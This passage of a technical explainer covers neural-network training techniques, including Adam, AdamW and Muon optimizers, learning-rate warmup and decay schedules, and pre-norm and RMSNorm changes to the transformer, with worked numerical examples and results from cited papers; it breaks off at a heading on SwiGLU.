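An ordinary residual network gives every earlier layer's output the same weight in the running total. In Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, each layer instead takes a weighted average of the earlier outputs, with learned weights that depend on the current token. *Depth Memory* (2026) notes that this requires keeping all the earlier outputs in memory. A version that uses less memory first adds up the outputs within blocks of layers, then takes the weighted average of the block totals.

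The gains so far are modest. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in test models with 5 to 15 billion weights. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 4.9 points. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) gives losses of 2.814 for ordinary residual connections, 2.785 for Attention Residuals and 2.739 for its own variant. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that another variant lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 1.7% to 8.2%.

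On that scale, Attention Residuals reduce loss by 1.7% and 2.9%, and the dual variant reduces it by 7.2%. The larger figures come from the papers that proposed the variants, so the lower ones are probably a safer guide to what another developer would gain.

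## Adam and other adaptive optimizers

The techniques described so far change the network so that gradients reach every layer at a usable size. Adaptive optimizers instead give each weight its own step size, based on its gradients so far. Adam, the best known, combines ideas that appeared between 1964 and 2012.

### From momentum to RMSProp

Plain SGD uses only the current gradient. Momentum, Boris Polyak's method of 1964, uses a running total in which older gradients gradually fade:

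m = βm + gradient

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m

With β = 0.9, a gradient that stays at 1 builds m up to 10, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 makes m alternate between about 0.53 and −0.53. Momentum therefore speeds up steady movement and damps zigzags. But all weights still share one learning rate, so a weight with a gradient a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times more slowly.

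Rprop, which Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published in 1993, uses only the sign of the gradient. Each weight has its own step size, which grows by 20% when the sign stays the same and halves when it flips. This works if the gradient is computed on the whole data set, but not with mini-batches. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.1 on nine mini-batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The average is zero, so the weight should stay where it is, but Rprop moves it one way nine times and the other way once.

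AdaGrad (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011) divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. Once training is under way, this divisor changes little from one mini-batch to the next, so gradients that sum to zero, such as nine small ones and a large one of opposite sign, still roughly cancel. Weights that rarely receive a gradient have a small sum and take larger steps. However, the sum never shrinks. If the gradient stays at 1, the 10,000th step is only 1% as long as the first.

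AdaGrad's step sizes shrink as its sum of squared gradients grows. RMSProp fixes this by replacing the sum with a running average of recent squared gradients. Geoffrey Hinton presented it in an online course in 2012 and never published it as a paper, so later work such as *Swing contract pricing* (2023) cites his lecture slides.

### How Adam works

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined momentum with RMSProp and corrected an error in the early averages. At step t, each weight with gradient g goes through four calculations:

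1. Average the gradients: m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Average their squares: v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Correct both averages: m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ).
4. Update the weight: new weight = old weight − α × m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

The suggested settings are a learning rate α of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero.

The third calculation corrects for m and v starting at zero, which makes them too small at first. If the gradient stays at g, then v equals (1 − β₂ᵗ)g² after t steps, and dividing by 1 − β₂ᵗ gives g². With β₂ = 0.999, the uncorrected v is 0.001g² after one step, so dividing the plain gradient by √v would make the first step about 32 times the learning rate. RMSProp has no such correction, and Kingma and Ba found that leaving it out often made training diverge when β₂ was close to 1.

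Now compare two weights, one with a constant gradient of 1 and the other with a constant gradient of 0.001. Both optimizers have a learning rate of 0.001:

| Gradient | SGD step | m̂ | √v̂ | Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.00100000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00099999 |

SGD moves the second weight a thousand times less than the first. Adam moves both by almost exactly the learning rate, because dividing m̂ by √v̂ cancels the size of the gradient.

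Adam helps when some layers receive much smaller gradients than others. No single SGD learning rate suits all of these layers, but Adam lets them learn at a similar speed. It also makes the learning rate easier to choose, because the rate sets roughly how far a weight can move in one step.

Adam takes shorter steps when the gradient is noisy. If the gradient alternates between 3 and −1, m̂ settles near the mean of 1, while √v̂ is about 2.2, so the step is a little under half the learning rate. Adam cannot recover the signal from a gradient that is almost entirely noise, and it does little to enlarge the steps from extremely small gradients. A constant gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ is much smaller than the default ε of 10⁻⁸, so the step is only 1% of the learning rate.

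Adam's advantage over SGD with momentum depended on the task even in Kingma and Ba's original tests. A linear classifier learned MNIST about as fast with either optimizer. Adam was much faster on film reviews, where each input recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in a review and was therefore mostly zeros.

### Convergence, generalization and weight decay

Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues published a counterexample with a single weight. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) restates it. In the smallest version, the weight must stay between −1 and 1, and there are three mini-batches, whose losses have slopes of 3, −1 and −1. The average slope is positive, so the best value is −1.

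In each pass through the data, SGD moves the weight three units down and two up, which is the right direction overall. With β₁ and β₂ both zero, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the weight one unit down and two up and ends at 1, the worst possible value. A β₂ close to 1 fixes this case, because all three gradients then have almost the same divisor. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which include the usual ones, Adam fails in the same way if there are enough mini-batches. Their remedy, AMSGrad, never lets v decrease.

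Most practitioners kept using the original Adam, and it rarely failed in this way. Yushun Zhang explains that the problem in the counterexample is chosen to defeat settings that are already fixed, whereas practitioners tune the settings to a fixed problem. He proves that, for a fixed problem, Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero if β₂ is above a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of mini-batches, so small batches need a larger β₂. Several groups training language models have reported that small-batch training improved when they raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.999.

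Ashia Wilson and colleagues raised a second objection in 2017, reporting that adaptive methods often did worse than SGD on unseen examples, even when they fitted the training data better. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), researchers mostly reserved Adam for speed runs and quick comparisons until about 2018.

Part of the problem was how Adam handled weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero to help prevent overfitting. Programmers usually implemented it by adding λ × weight to the gradient. This works in SGD, but Adam divides the whole sum by √v̂, so weights with larger gradients decay less, for no good reason. For example, with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, Adam pulls a weight of 1 towards zero by 0.000001 per step if its noisy gradients have a typical size of 10, and by 0.0001, a hundred times as much, if their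 typical size is 0.1.

AdamW, by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, keeps the decay out of the gradient and subtracts learning rate × λ × weight directly from each weight. Both weights then shrink by 0.00001. Loshchilov and Hutter reported that this made Adam competitive with SGD on image classification. AdamW is still the default for training large models, according to *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026).

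### Why transformers seem to need Adam

SGD with momentum trains convolutional networks about as well as Adam, but it usually does much worse on transformers. One explanation is that the parts of a transformer differ greatly in curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Large steps overshoot where curvature is high, so a learning rate that is safe for those parts trains the others too slowly.

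Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, measured the spread of curvatures in several networks. Across the whole network, the spread was similar in transformers and convolutional networks. But in transformers it varied much more between blocks of weights, such as those in the attention layers and those in the embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers. On the paper's scale, the average difference between blocks was about 0.1 in two convolutional networks, 53 in BERT, 83 in GPT-2 and 286 in a vision transformer. SGD fell further behind Adam as this difference grew.

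They also tested the idea on a small ordinary network instead of a transformer. As they rescaled its layers to make them less alike, SGD fell further behind Adam. They claimed only that unequal curvature is one important cause. Yushun Zhang's thesis adds some support with Adam-mini, a version of Adam that uses one step size for all the weights in a block. It matches Adam's performance with half the memory, so differences between blocks probably matter more than differences within them.

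In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attribute Adam's advantage to word frequencies in the data. A few words are very common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of any text. In a simplified version of their argument, each word has its own weight w and a loss of ½w² times the word's frequency. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies w by (1 − learning rate × frequency). For a word that makes up 10% of the text, a learning rate of 10 reaches the minimum, w = 0, in one step, and any rate above 20 diverges. But at a rate of 10, a word that makes up 0.01% of the text needs about 700 steps to get halfway. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the gradient moves both weights equally fast, and Adam behaves similarly.

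To test this outside language, Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new categories to MNIST by stamping barcodes on copies of its images. Each new category had five images, but together they made up half the data. Gradient descent learned the original ten digits and almost nothing of the new half, while Adam learned both. When a residual network was trained on ImageNet, SGD and Adam did equally well if all categories were equally common, but SGD fell behind if the categories were distributed like word frequencies.

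Srećković and colleagues approached the question from the other side and looked for conditions in which SGD works. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. The results are perplexities on new text (lower is better):

| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
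| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

At a batch size of 64, SGD came within 7% of Adam. In longer runs with 8 or 16 sequences per batch, it slightly beat Adam on models of 410 million and 1 billion weights. SGD fell behind at large batch sizes partly because the amount of text was fixed, so larger batches meant fewer steps. It caught up when it had more steps.

Adam gains more from a large batch than SGD does because its steps depend on the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true slope for a weight is 1, and each example adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. With one example, a sign-based optimizer moves in the right direction 54% of the time, so its average progress is 8% of a full step. With 64 examples, the average is 58%, and with 1,024 it is nearly 100%. With SGD, a larger batch makes the steps less noisy but leaves the average step unchanged.

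Unequal curvature and rare words therefore cannot explain the gap by themselves, because both are present at every batch size. But they may determine how quickly SGD falls behind. In the experiments of Srećković and colleagues, large batches hurt SGD most on rare words, as Kunstner and colleagues would predict, while small batches did not have this effect.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam and SGD on text, images, molecules and DNA. In most cases SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely. On DNA, whose five symbols are almost equally common, Adam was ahead even with one sequence per batch, so a gap can exist without rare words. A residual network for images still did better with SGD at a batch size of 65,536.

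The crossover also depends on techniques from earlier sections. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD's loss on this residual network was 13% lower than Adam's. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization reduced SGD's lead to 7%, and then replacing the ReLU with the GELU eliminated it. Changing the convolutions as well left Adam 12% ahead. In a language model, using Adam only for the output layer and SGD everywhere else closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam.

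Adam is therefore useful in practice largely because it makes large batches efficient, and developers need large batches to spread training over many chips. Adam also worked over a wider range of settings in these experiments. In small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2 from the choice of optimizer, and the gain did not appear to grow with compute.

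### Muon

Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers, but they form a matrix that turns the layer's inputs into outputs. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this structure. For example, a momentum matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) multiplies a change in its inputs by 10 if both rise by the same amount, but by only 0.1 if one rises as much as the other falls. These factors are the matrix's singular values.

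A step proportional to this matrix would hardly change how the layer responds to the difference between its inputs. All four entries are positive, so with steady gradients Adam changes all four weights by the same amount, which affects only the response to the inputs' sum. Muon orthogonalizes the matrix by setting both singular values to 1, which gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer then learns equally fast in both directions. The new matrix preserves lengths, like the orthogonal starting weights described earlier.

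Such imbalances are common in practice. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) reports that the singular values of momentum matrices in three language models vary widely, and that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on all three.

Computing singular values exactly at every step would be too slow, as *Musec* (2026) notes. Muon instead uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, an operation that AI chips do very fast. The simplest form first scales the matrix X so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each round turns every singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Muon uses a faster version of the formula that brings the values only roughly to 1.

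Muon averages gradients and then orthogonalizes the average, whereas an earlier method, Orthogonal-SGDM, orthogonalized each gradient before averaging. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) reports that averaging first works significantly better, particularly for language models. A single mini-batch's gradient contains many weak directions that are mostly noise, and orthogonalizing it would amplify them. Averaging first removes much of that noise.

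Muon came out of an open competition to train small networks as fast as possible. According to its page on PyPI, the index of Python software, Muon improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. Muon also cut the time to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip.

Developers trained larger models with Muon in 2025. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, rescaled Muon's steps so that developers could reuse settings they had tuned for AdamW. In an orthogonalized matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, the typical entry is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, and larger matrices have smaller entries. Moonshot's adjustment multiplies the step by 0.2 times the square root of the larger dimension. This makes the typical entry 0.2 in a matrix of any size, which is close to the size of AdamW's updates. PyTorch now offers the adjustment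 in its standard library.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the training compute, although the gains have been smaller in comparisons with better-tuned AdamW baselines. By 2026, Essential AI, Kimi and DeepSeek had reported using versions of Muon in large-scale training. Most Muon implementations still use AdamW for the embedding, normalization and output layers.

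Muon is also harder to run across many GPUs. Large training runs split each weight matrix across several GPUs, but orthogonalizing the pieces separately does not give the same result as orthogonalizing the whole. The AliceAI developers therefore collect each momentum matrix on one GPU, orthogonalize it there and send the pieces back. Their implementation roughly halved the time per optimizer step in the final training run.

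*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that Muon is typically faster only early in training. The paper's language-model experiments suggest that switching to AdamW later can keep the early progress and reach a better final result.

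## Warmup and learning-rate schedules

SGD, Adam and Muon all multiply their steps by a learning rate. Most training runs raise it gradually at the start (warmup) and lower it later (decay).

### Why a fixed step size is not enough

Mini-batch gradients are noisy. Near a minimum of the loss the true gradient is almost zero, but each mini-batch still pushes the weights in some direction, so SGD keeps bouncing around the minimum. Take a single weight w with a loss of ½w², whose slope is w, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every gradient:

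| Learning rate | Starting distance left after 100 steps, noise aside | Typical distance from the minimum in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.07 |

A high learning rate gets near the minimum quickly but stays further from it than a low rate, which takes much longer. Starting with a high rate and then lowering it gives both advantages. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model training in the same way. Early on, the model mainly has to move away from its random starting weights, and later gradient noise slows it down.

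In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro worked out how fast the steps of such a method should shrink. If ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, their conditions are

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞

η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the method travel as far as it needs to. The second keeps the total variance of the noise finite, because each step adds variance proportional to the squared rate. A rate of 1/t meets both, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares add up to about 1.64. A constant rate breaks the second condition, and a rate of 1/t² breaks the first. In the example, a rate of 1/t makes w an average of all the noise so far, so the typical distance from the minimum is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

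These conditions guarantee only that training eventually converges. A learning rate of 1/t falls to a thousandth of its initial value within a thousand steps, when a deep network still needs much more training. Practitioners have mostly chosen schedules by trial and error instead.

### The common schedules

In the formulas below, η is the peak learning rate, W is the number of warmup steps, T is the total number of steps, and D is the length of the final cooldown, if there is one. The last two columns assume 1,000 warmup steps, 100,000 total steps and a 20,000-step cooldown.

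| Schedule | Rate at step t, after warmup | Halfway | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step decay | η × 0.1ᵏ after k drops | 0.1η | 0.001η |
| Inverse square root | η√(W/t) | 0.14η | 0.11η |
| Cosine | ½η(1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))) | 0.51η | 0.025η |
| Linear | η(T − t)/(T − W) | 0.51η | 0.10η |
| Warmup-stable-decay | η, then η(T − t)/D for the last D steps | η | 0.5η |

Step decay was popular for image networks. The values in the table follow *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), which divided the rate by ten after 30, 60 and 80 of 90 epochs (passes through the data). The original transformer used an inverse-square-root schedule, which does not require choosing the length of training in advance.

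Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced the cosine schedule for image networks in 2016, with restarts that returned the learning rate to its peak several times. Language-model developers dropped the restarts and usually let the rate fall to 10% of its peak instead of zero. GPT-3, Chinchilla and the first two generations of Llama all used this version.

### Training ImageNet in an hour

Goyal and his colleagues at Facebook wanted to split the training of a 50-layer residual network across 256 GPUs. To keep the GPUs busy, they raised the batch size from 256 images to 8,192. Each pass through the data then had 32 times fewer steps, so each step had to be larger. They used the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size grows by a factor of k, so the rate rose from 0.1 to 3.2. Alex Krizhevsky had used this rule in 2014, but his error rose by about one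 percentage point when he raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024 images.

The rule assumes that the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, so one step k times as large can replace them. On a noise-free loss of ½hw² with curvature h = 0.01, 32 steps at a rate of 0.1 leave about 97% of w, and so does one step at 3.2. With h = 1, the small steps leave about 3% of w, but the large step turns w into −2.2w, and repeating it makes w grow without limit.

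Early in training the network changes quickly and the assumption fails. Goyal and colleagues therefore started at 0.1 and raised the rate by an equal amount at every step until it reached 3.2 after five epochs, or about 780 steps. They compared this with two alternatives, using five runs of each:

| Batch size | Warmup | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | none | 24.84% |
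| 8,192 | five epochs at 0.1, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | gradual rise | 23.74% |

The original residual networks of 2015 had used a constant low rate at the start, but here the jump to 3.2 made the error spike, and training never fully recovered. The scaling rule mattered even more than warmup. Leaving the rate at 0.1 gave an error of 41.67%, and multiplying it by √32 instead of 32 gave 26.22%. Starting each residual branch at zero also helped, since the error was 24.11% without it.

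Training time fell from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256. Total GPU-hours rose slightly, from 232 to 256, so the method saved no computation and its compute-equivalent gain was about 1. The error began to rise at batch sizes above 8,192, and training diverged above 65,536.

### Unreliable averages in Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam, and they often need warmup even at ordinary batch sizes. In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate German into English. Its training loss stayed around 10 without warmup and fell below 3 with it.

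Liu and colleagues attributed Adam's need for warmup to its running average of squared gradients, which is based on very few mini-batches at first. If a weight's gradients are typically around 1 but the first happens to be 0.001, Adam's divisor for that weight starts out a thousand times too small. To test this explanation, they froze the weights for 2,000 steps while collecting squared gradients. Adam then trained well without warmup.

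They also proposed RAdam, which multiplies each step by a factor that grows as the average becomes more reliable. With β₂ = 0.999, the factor is 0.017 at step 5, 0.22 at step 100 and 0.65 at step 1,000. This is effectively a warmup, and *Ranger21* (2021) reports that an ordinary linear warmup over 2,000 steps behaved similarly.

Adam's first step moves every weight by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so a small divisor does not by itself make the step too long. But the step can be too long for a weight that is already close to its best value. For example, a weight that is 0.001 from its best value, with a curvature of 1, has a gradient of 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam moves it by 0.01 and leaves it nine times as far away on the other side.

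### Large gradients and high curvature

Ruibin Xiong and colleagues gave a different explanation of why warmup helps in 2020. The original transformer normalizes after each residual addition, so its gradients near the output are large at the start of training, which makes large steps risky. Moving the normalization layer inside the residual branch lets developers drop warmup.

In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) studied the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. For the loss ½hw², which has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w shrinks only if h is less than 2/η. This limit is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.625 at 3.2.

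In their experiments with SGD and momentum, training succeeded only when the sharpness stayed near or below this limit. A rate slightly too high for the current sharpness made training unstable until the weights reached a flatter region where the rate was safe. Warmup repeats this process in small stages. For example, an image network without batch normalization diverged within three steps at a rate of 0.1. With 1,000 steps of warmup, its sharpness fell as the rate rose, and it trained successfully at the same peak rate.

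### Which experiments separate the explanations

Unreliable averages in Adam are not the whole reason warmup helps, because the networks of both Goyal and Gilmer used SGD and also benefited from warmup. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) found that Adam without warmup was unstable at high learning rates even when each gradient was computed on the whole data set, which removes sampling noise. Adam's stability depended on the sharpness after dividing by its running averages, and this sharpness started very high because some weights had gradients near zero.

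Kalra and Barkeshli also started Adam's averages of squared gradients at random values of the same overall size as the real ones. Training improved even though these values contained no information about individual weights. The frozen-weights test of Liu and colleagues also fits this explanation, because averaging over 2,000 mini-batches removes most of the tiny divisors as well as the uncertainty.

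Large gradients near the output may well explain why the original transformer needs warmup, but they do not explain why the image networks need it. The curvature explanation covers more cases. It implies that a network that starts in a flat region should need little warmup, and Kalra and Barkeshli found this for image networks trained with SGD and μP starting weights. It also implies that better starting weights could replace warmup. Gilmer and colleagues compared the two on a 50-layer residual network without batch normalization. With warmup, the network reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The published results for two initialization methods, Fixup and GradInit, were 76.0% and 76.2%.

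Initial sharpness does not fully determine whether a network needs warmup. Some of Gilmer and colleagues' transformers began below the limit, but their sharpness rose rapidly in the first few steps and they diverged without warmup. Normalization also affects the need for warmup. Mehmeti-Göpel (2024), in *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, proves that in properly normalized networks the layers' effective learning speeds become equal over time, even if the gradients explode at first. Warmup gives the layers time to adjust before the steps become large.

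Recent theory partly explains why warmup helps. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume that curvature falls as the loss falls, which they also observed early in training. Under this assumption, the largest safe learning rate rises as training progresses, and they prove that raising the rate to match converges faster than keeping it fixed. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) starts from a similar assumption for Muon and related optimizers and derives a warmup followed by decay. Its automatic choice of warmup length matched or beat the best hand-tuned schedules in tests that included language models of 124 and 210 million weights.

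### How long warmup should last

Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helps mainly by making a higher peak rate possible, and that lengthening it at the same peak adds little. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) found in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* that the length matters more than this. They trained language models of 60 to 350 million weights for 128,000 steps and tuned the peak rate and the warmup together. The best runs spent between 23% and 39% of their steps on warmup, far more than needed to prevent divergence. Runs with longer warmups performed worse early in training but better later.

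They attribute this to directions in which the curvature is just below the limit. At a curvature of 19 and a rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so it shrinks slowly. At half that rate, each step multiplies it by 0.05. A long warmup therefore removes errors that would linger at the peak rate. But the benefit was small. Across the peak rates they fitted, the loss after a warmup of about 1,000 steps was on average 0.014 higher than with the best length they tested.

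### Constant rates with a short cooldown

The cosine schedule works best only if its length matches the length of training. If a run stops early, the learning rate is still high and the noise remains. If the run continues past the planned end, the rate is too low to make much progress. Comparing a model at three training lengths therefore takes three separate runs.

Warmup-stable-decay avoids this, because a developer can start a cooldown from any saved copy of the model and later resume the main run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) tested it on language models. In a model with 210 million weights, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine schedule almost exactly. The best constant learning rate was about half the best peak rate for cosine. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, had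 an average benchmark score of 46.23 with a cooldown and 46.26 with cosine. The two schedules also had matching losses in a short run with 8 billion weights.

They also found that a curved cooldown works better than a straight line. The learning rate is the peak rate times 1 − √s, where s is the fraction of the cooldown completed, so it halves in the first quarter of the cooldown. In a run of 200,000 steps, such a cooldown nearly matched a cosine schedule with only 10,000 steps.

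The compute-equivalent gain for a single run is therefore about 1, but a study of many training lengths needs much less compute. Hägele and colleagues halved the compute for their own study and estimated that the Chinchilla experiments could have used 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

Later tests mostly agree. In *IMU-1* (2026), a 20% cooldown gave the same loss as cosine, 3.125. A 10% cooldown gave 3.234, which was worse than no cooldown (3.188), so factors other than cooldown length probably affected these results. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English models, reports that long cooldowns beat cosine in test runs of about 2 trillion tokens. The production models then used the same schedule.

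The loss drops sharply during a cooldown. This fits the example at the start of this section, in which a lower learning rate leaves less noise. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp et al., 2025) reports that convex theory reproduces the loss curves of large models. The agreement is surprising because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

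### Schedule-free training

Averaging the weights over many steps also reduces noise, so it might replace decay altogether. Aaron Defazio and colleagues built an optimizer on this idea in 2024. It keeps a fast-moving set of weights z and a running average x, and computes each gradient at a point y between them:

y = (1 − β)z + βx

z = z − learning rate × gradient at y

x = (1 − 1/t)x + z/t

With β = 0.9, the method computes the gradient at a point close to the average, x, while z keeps taking full-sized steps. The finished model uses x, which is ready at any time without a cooldown.

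Hägele and colleagues tested this method with AdamW on their model of 210 million weights. It did very well with one choice of momentum settings, but the loss rose towards the end with another. A cooldown matched or beat it in both cases. Averaging the weights of a constant-rate run also helped a great deal but did not match a cooldown.

### Decay to zero

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with 111 million to 1.7 billion weights. They found that decaying the learning rate linearly to zero gave the lowest loss when each schedule used its best peak rate. A model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss after 80 training tokens per weight with decay to zero than after 200 with decay to 10% of the peak. This saves 60% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of at least 2.5.

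One explanation for this result is that the weights under AdamW can be treated as a moving average of past updates. The average covers roughly 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Lowering the learning rate averages over more updates, which removes more noise. Cosine decay to zero gives the last updates too little weight because the learning rate is already tiny well before training ends. Still, it did only slightly worse than linear decay at 20 training tokens per weight.

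The gain grows with the length of training, since noise matters more in long runs. The factor of 2.5 applies to models trained on far more than about 20 tokens per weight, the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Many developers train this long because smaller models are cheaper to run.

A lower loss may not mean a more useful model. In the test with 1 billion weights, Hägele and colleagues' model scored slightly lower on the benchmarks with cosine decay to zero (45.88) than with decay to 10% (46.26), although decay to zero had lowered the loss in their other experiments. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that models fine-tune better if their main training skips decay.

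## Small changes to the transformer since 2019

The 2017 transformer already had ReLUs, scaled starting weights, layer normalization and residual connections, and its designers trained it with Adam and warmup. Attention has kept its basic form since then, but developers have changed almost everything around it. For instance, the modern baseline that Gundlach and colleagues used differs from the original in its normalization, its activation function and how it represents word order.

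### The original block

Each layer of a transformer has two branches. The attention branch passes information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector x into a query q, a key k and a value v, and the score between two tokens is

score = q · k/√d

where q comes from one token, k comes from the other, and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the branch outputs the average of the values with those weights. Several sets of matrices, called heads, do this in parallel. The feed-forward branch then processes each token separately, computing max(0, xW₁)W₂. After each branch, the network adds the branch's output to its input and applies layer normalization.

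### Normalizing before the branch

The original order, now called post-norm, and its replacement, pre-norm, differ only in where the normalization LN sits:

post-norm: new x = LN(x + F(x))

pre-norm: new x = x + F(LN(x))

Pre-norm also needs one more normalization after the last layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how this affects the gradients behind the warmup problem described earlier. A normalization layer divides the signal by its size, and during backpropagation it divides the gradient by the same amount. In a pre-norm network, the running total grows with depth. After 12 layers its squared size is between 7 and 19 times its starting value, so the final normalization shrinks the gradient by a factor of 2.6 to 4.4. In a post-norm network, the squared size before each normalization is only about 1.5 at any depth,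 and the gradients near the output stay large.

They then trained both designs to translate German into English. BLEU is a translation score, and higher is better:

| Design | Warmup | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | none | 8.45 |
| Post-norm | 500 steps | 31.16 or 2.77, depending on the peak learning rate |
| Post-norm | 4,000 steps | about 34 |
| Pre-norm | none | about 34 |

Pre-norm also trained faster. After nine passes through the data, it gave nearly the same result as post-norm did after fifteen, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. Xiong and colleagues reported a 40% speed-up on the language model BERT, but they trained the pre-norm model at three times the learning rate of the post-norm model. The post-norm model diverged at the higher rate.

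*Transformers without Tears* (2019) independently found that pre-norm trains without warmup, while post-norm often fails without it, even with only five or six layers. However, *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm usually gives better results if training converges. Developers of large models mostly chose pre-norm anyway because it trains more reliably.

The idea behind pre-norm predates the transformer by a year. Kaiming He and colleagues moved normalization into the branches of their image networks in 2016, and several groups were using pre-norm transformers by 2019.

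### RMSNorm

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that layer normalization helps by rescaling the values, not by subtracting their mean. Their RMSNorm therefore skips the subtraction:

new aᵢ = gᵢ × aᵢ/RMS(a), where RMS(a) = √((a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n)

and gᵢ is a learned scale. For the earlier example of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the root mean square is 5.48, and with scales of 1 the results are 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. Layer normalization would centre them on zero.

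The aim was speed. In a recurrent translation network, layer normalization raised the time for 1,000 training steps from 399 to 665 seconds, and RMSNorm brought it down to 501 with about the same translation quality. The transformer gained less:

| Normalization | BLEU (2014 test) | BLEU (2017 test) | Seconds per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails to train | fails to train | 210 |
| Layer normalization | 26.6 | 27.7 | 248 |
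| RMSNorm | 26.8 | 27.7 | 231 |

RMSNorm removed almost half of the time that normalization added, but this saved only 7% of the total time. Zhang and Sennrich reported savings of 7% to 64%. The 64% came from a model that matches images with captions, using a variant that estimates the root mean square from a sixteenth of the values. Full RMSNorm saved 41% in that model.

Better software has since narrowed the speed gap. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) points out that layer normalization now has highly optimized code, and that RMSNorm needs equally specialized code to compete. RMSNorm does not depend on attention, so anyone with layer normalization, which dates from 2016, could have found it by deleting a term.

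### SwiGLU
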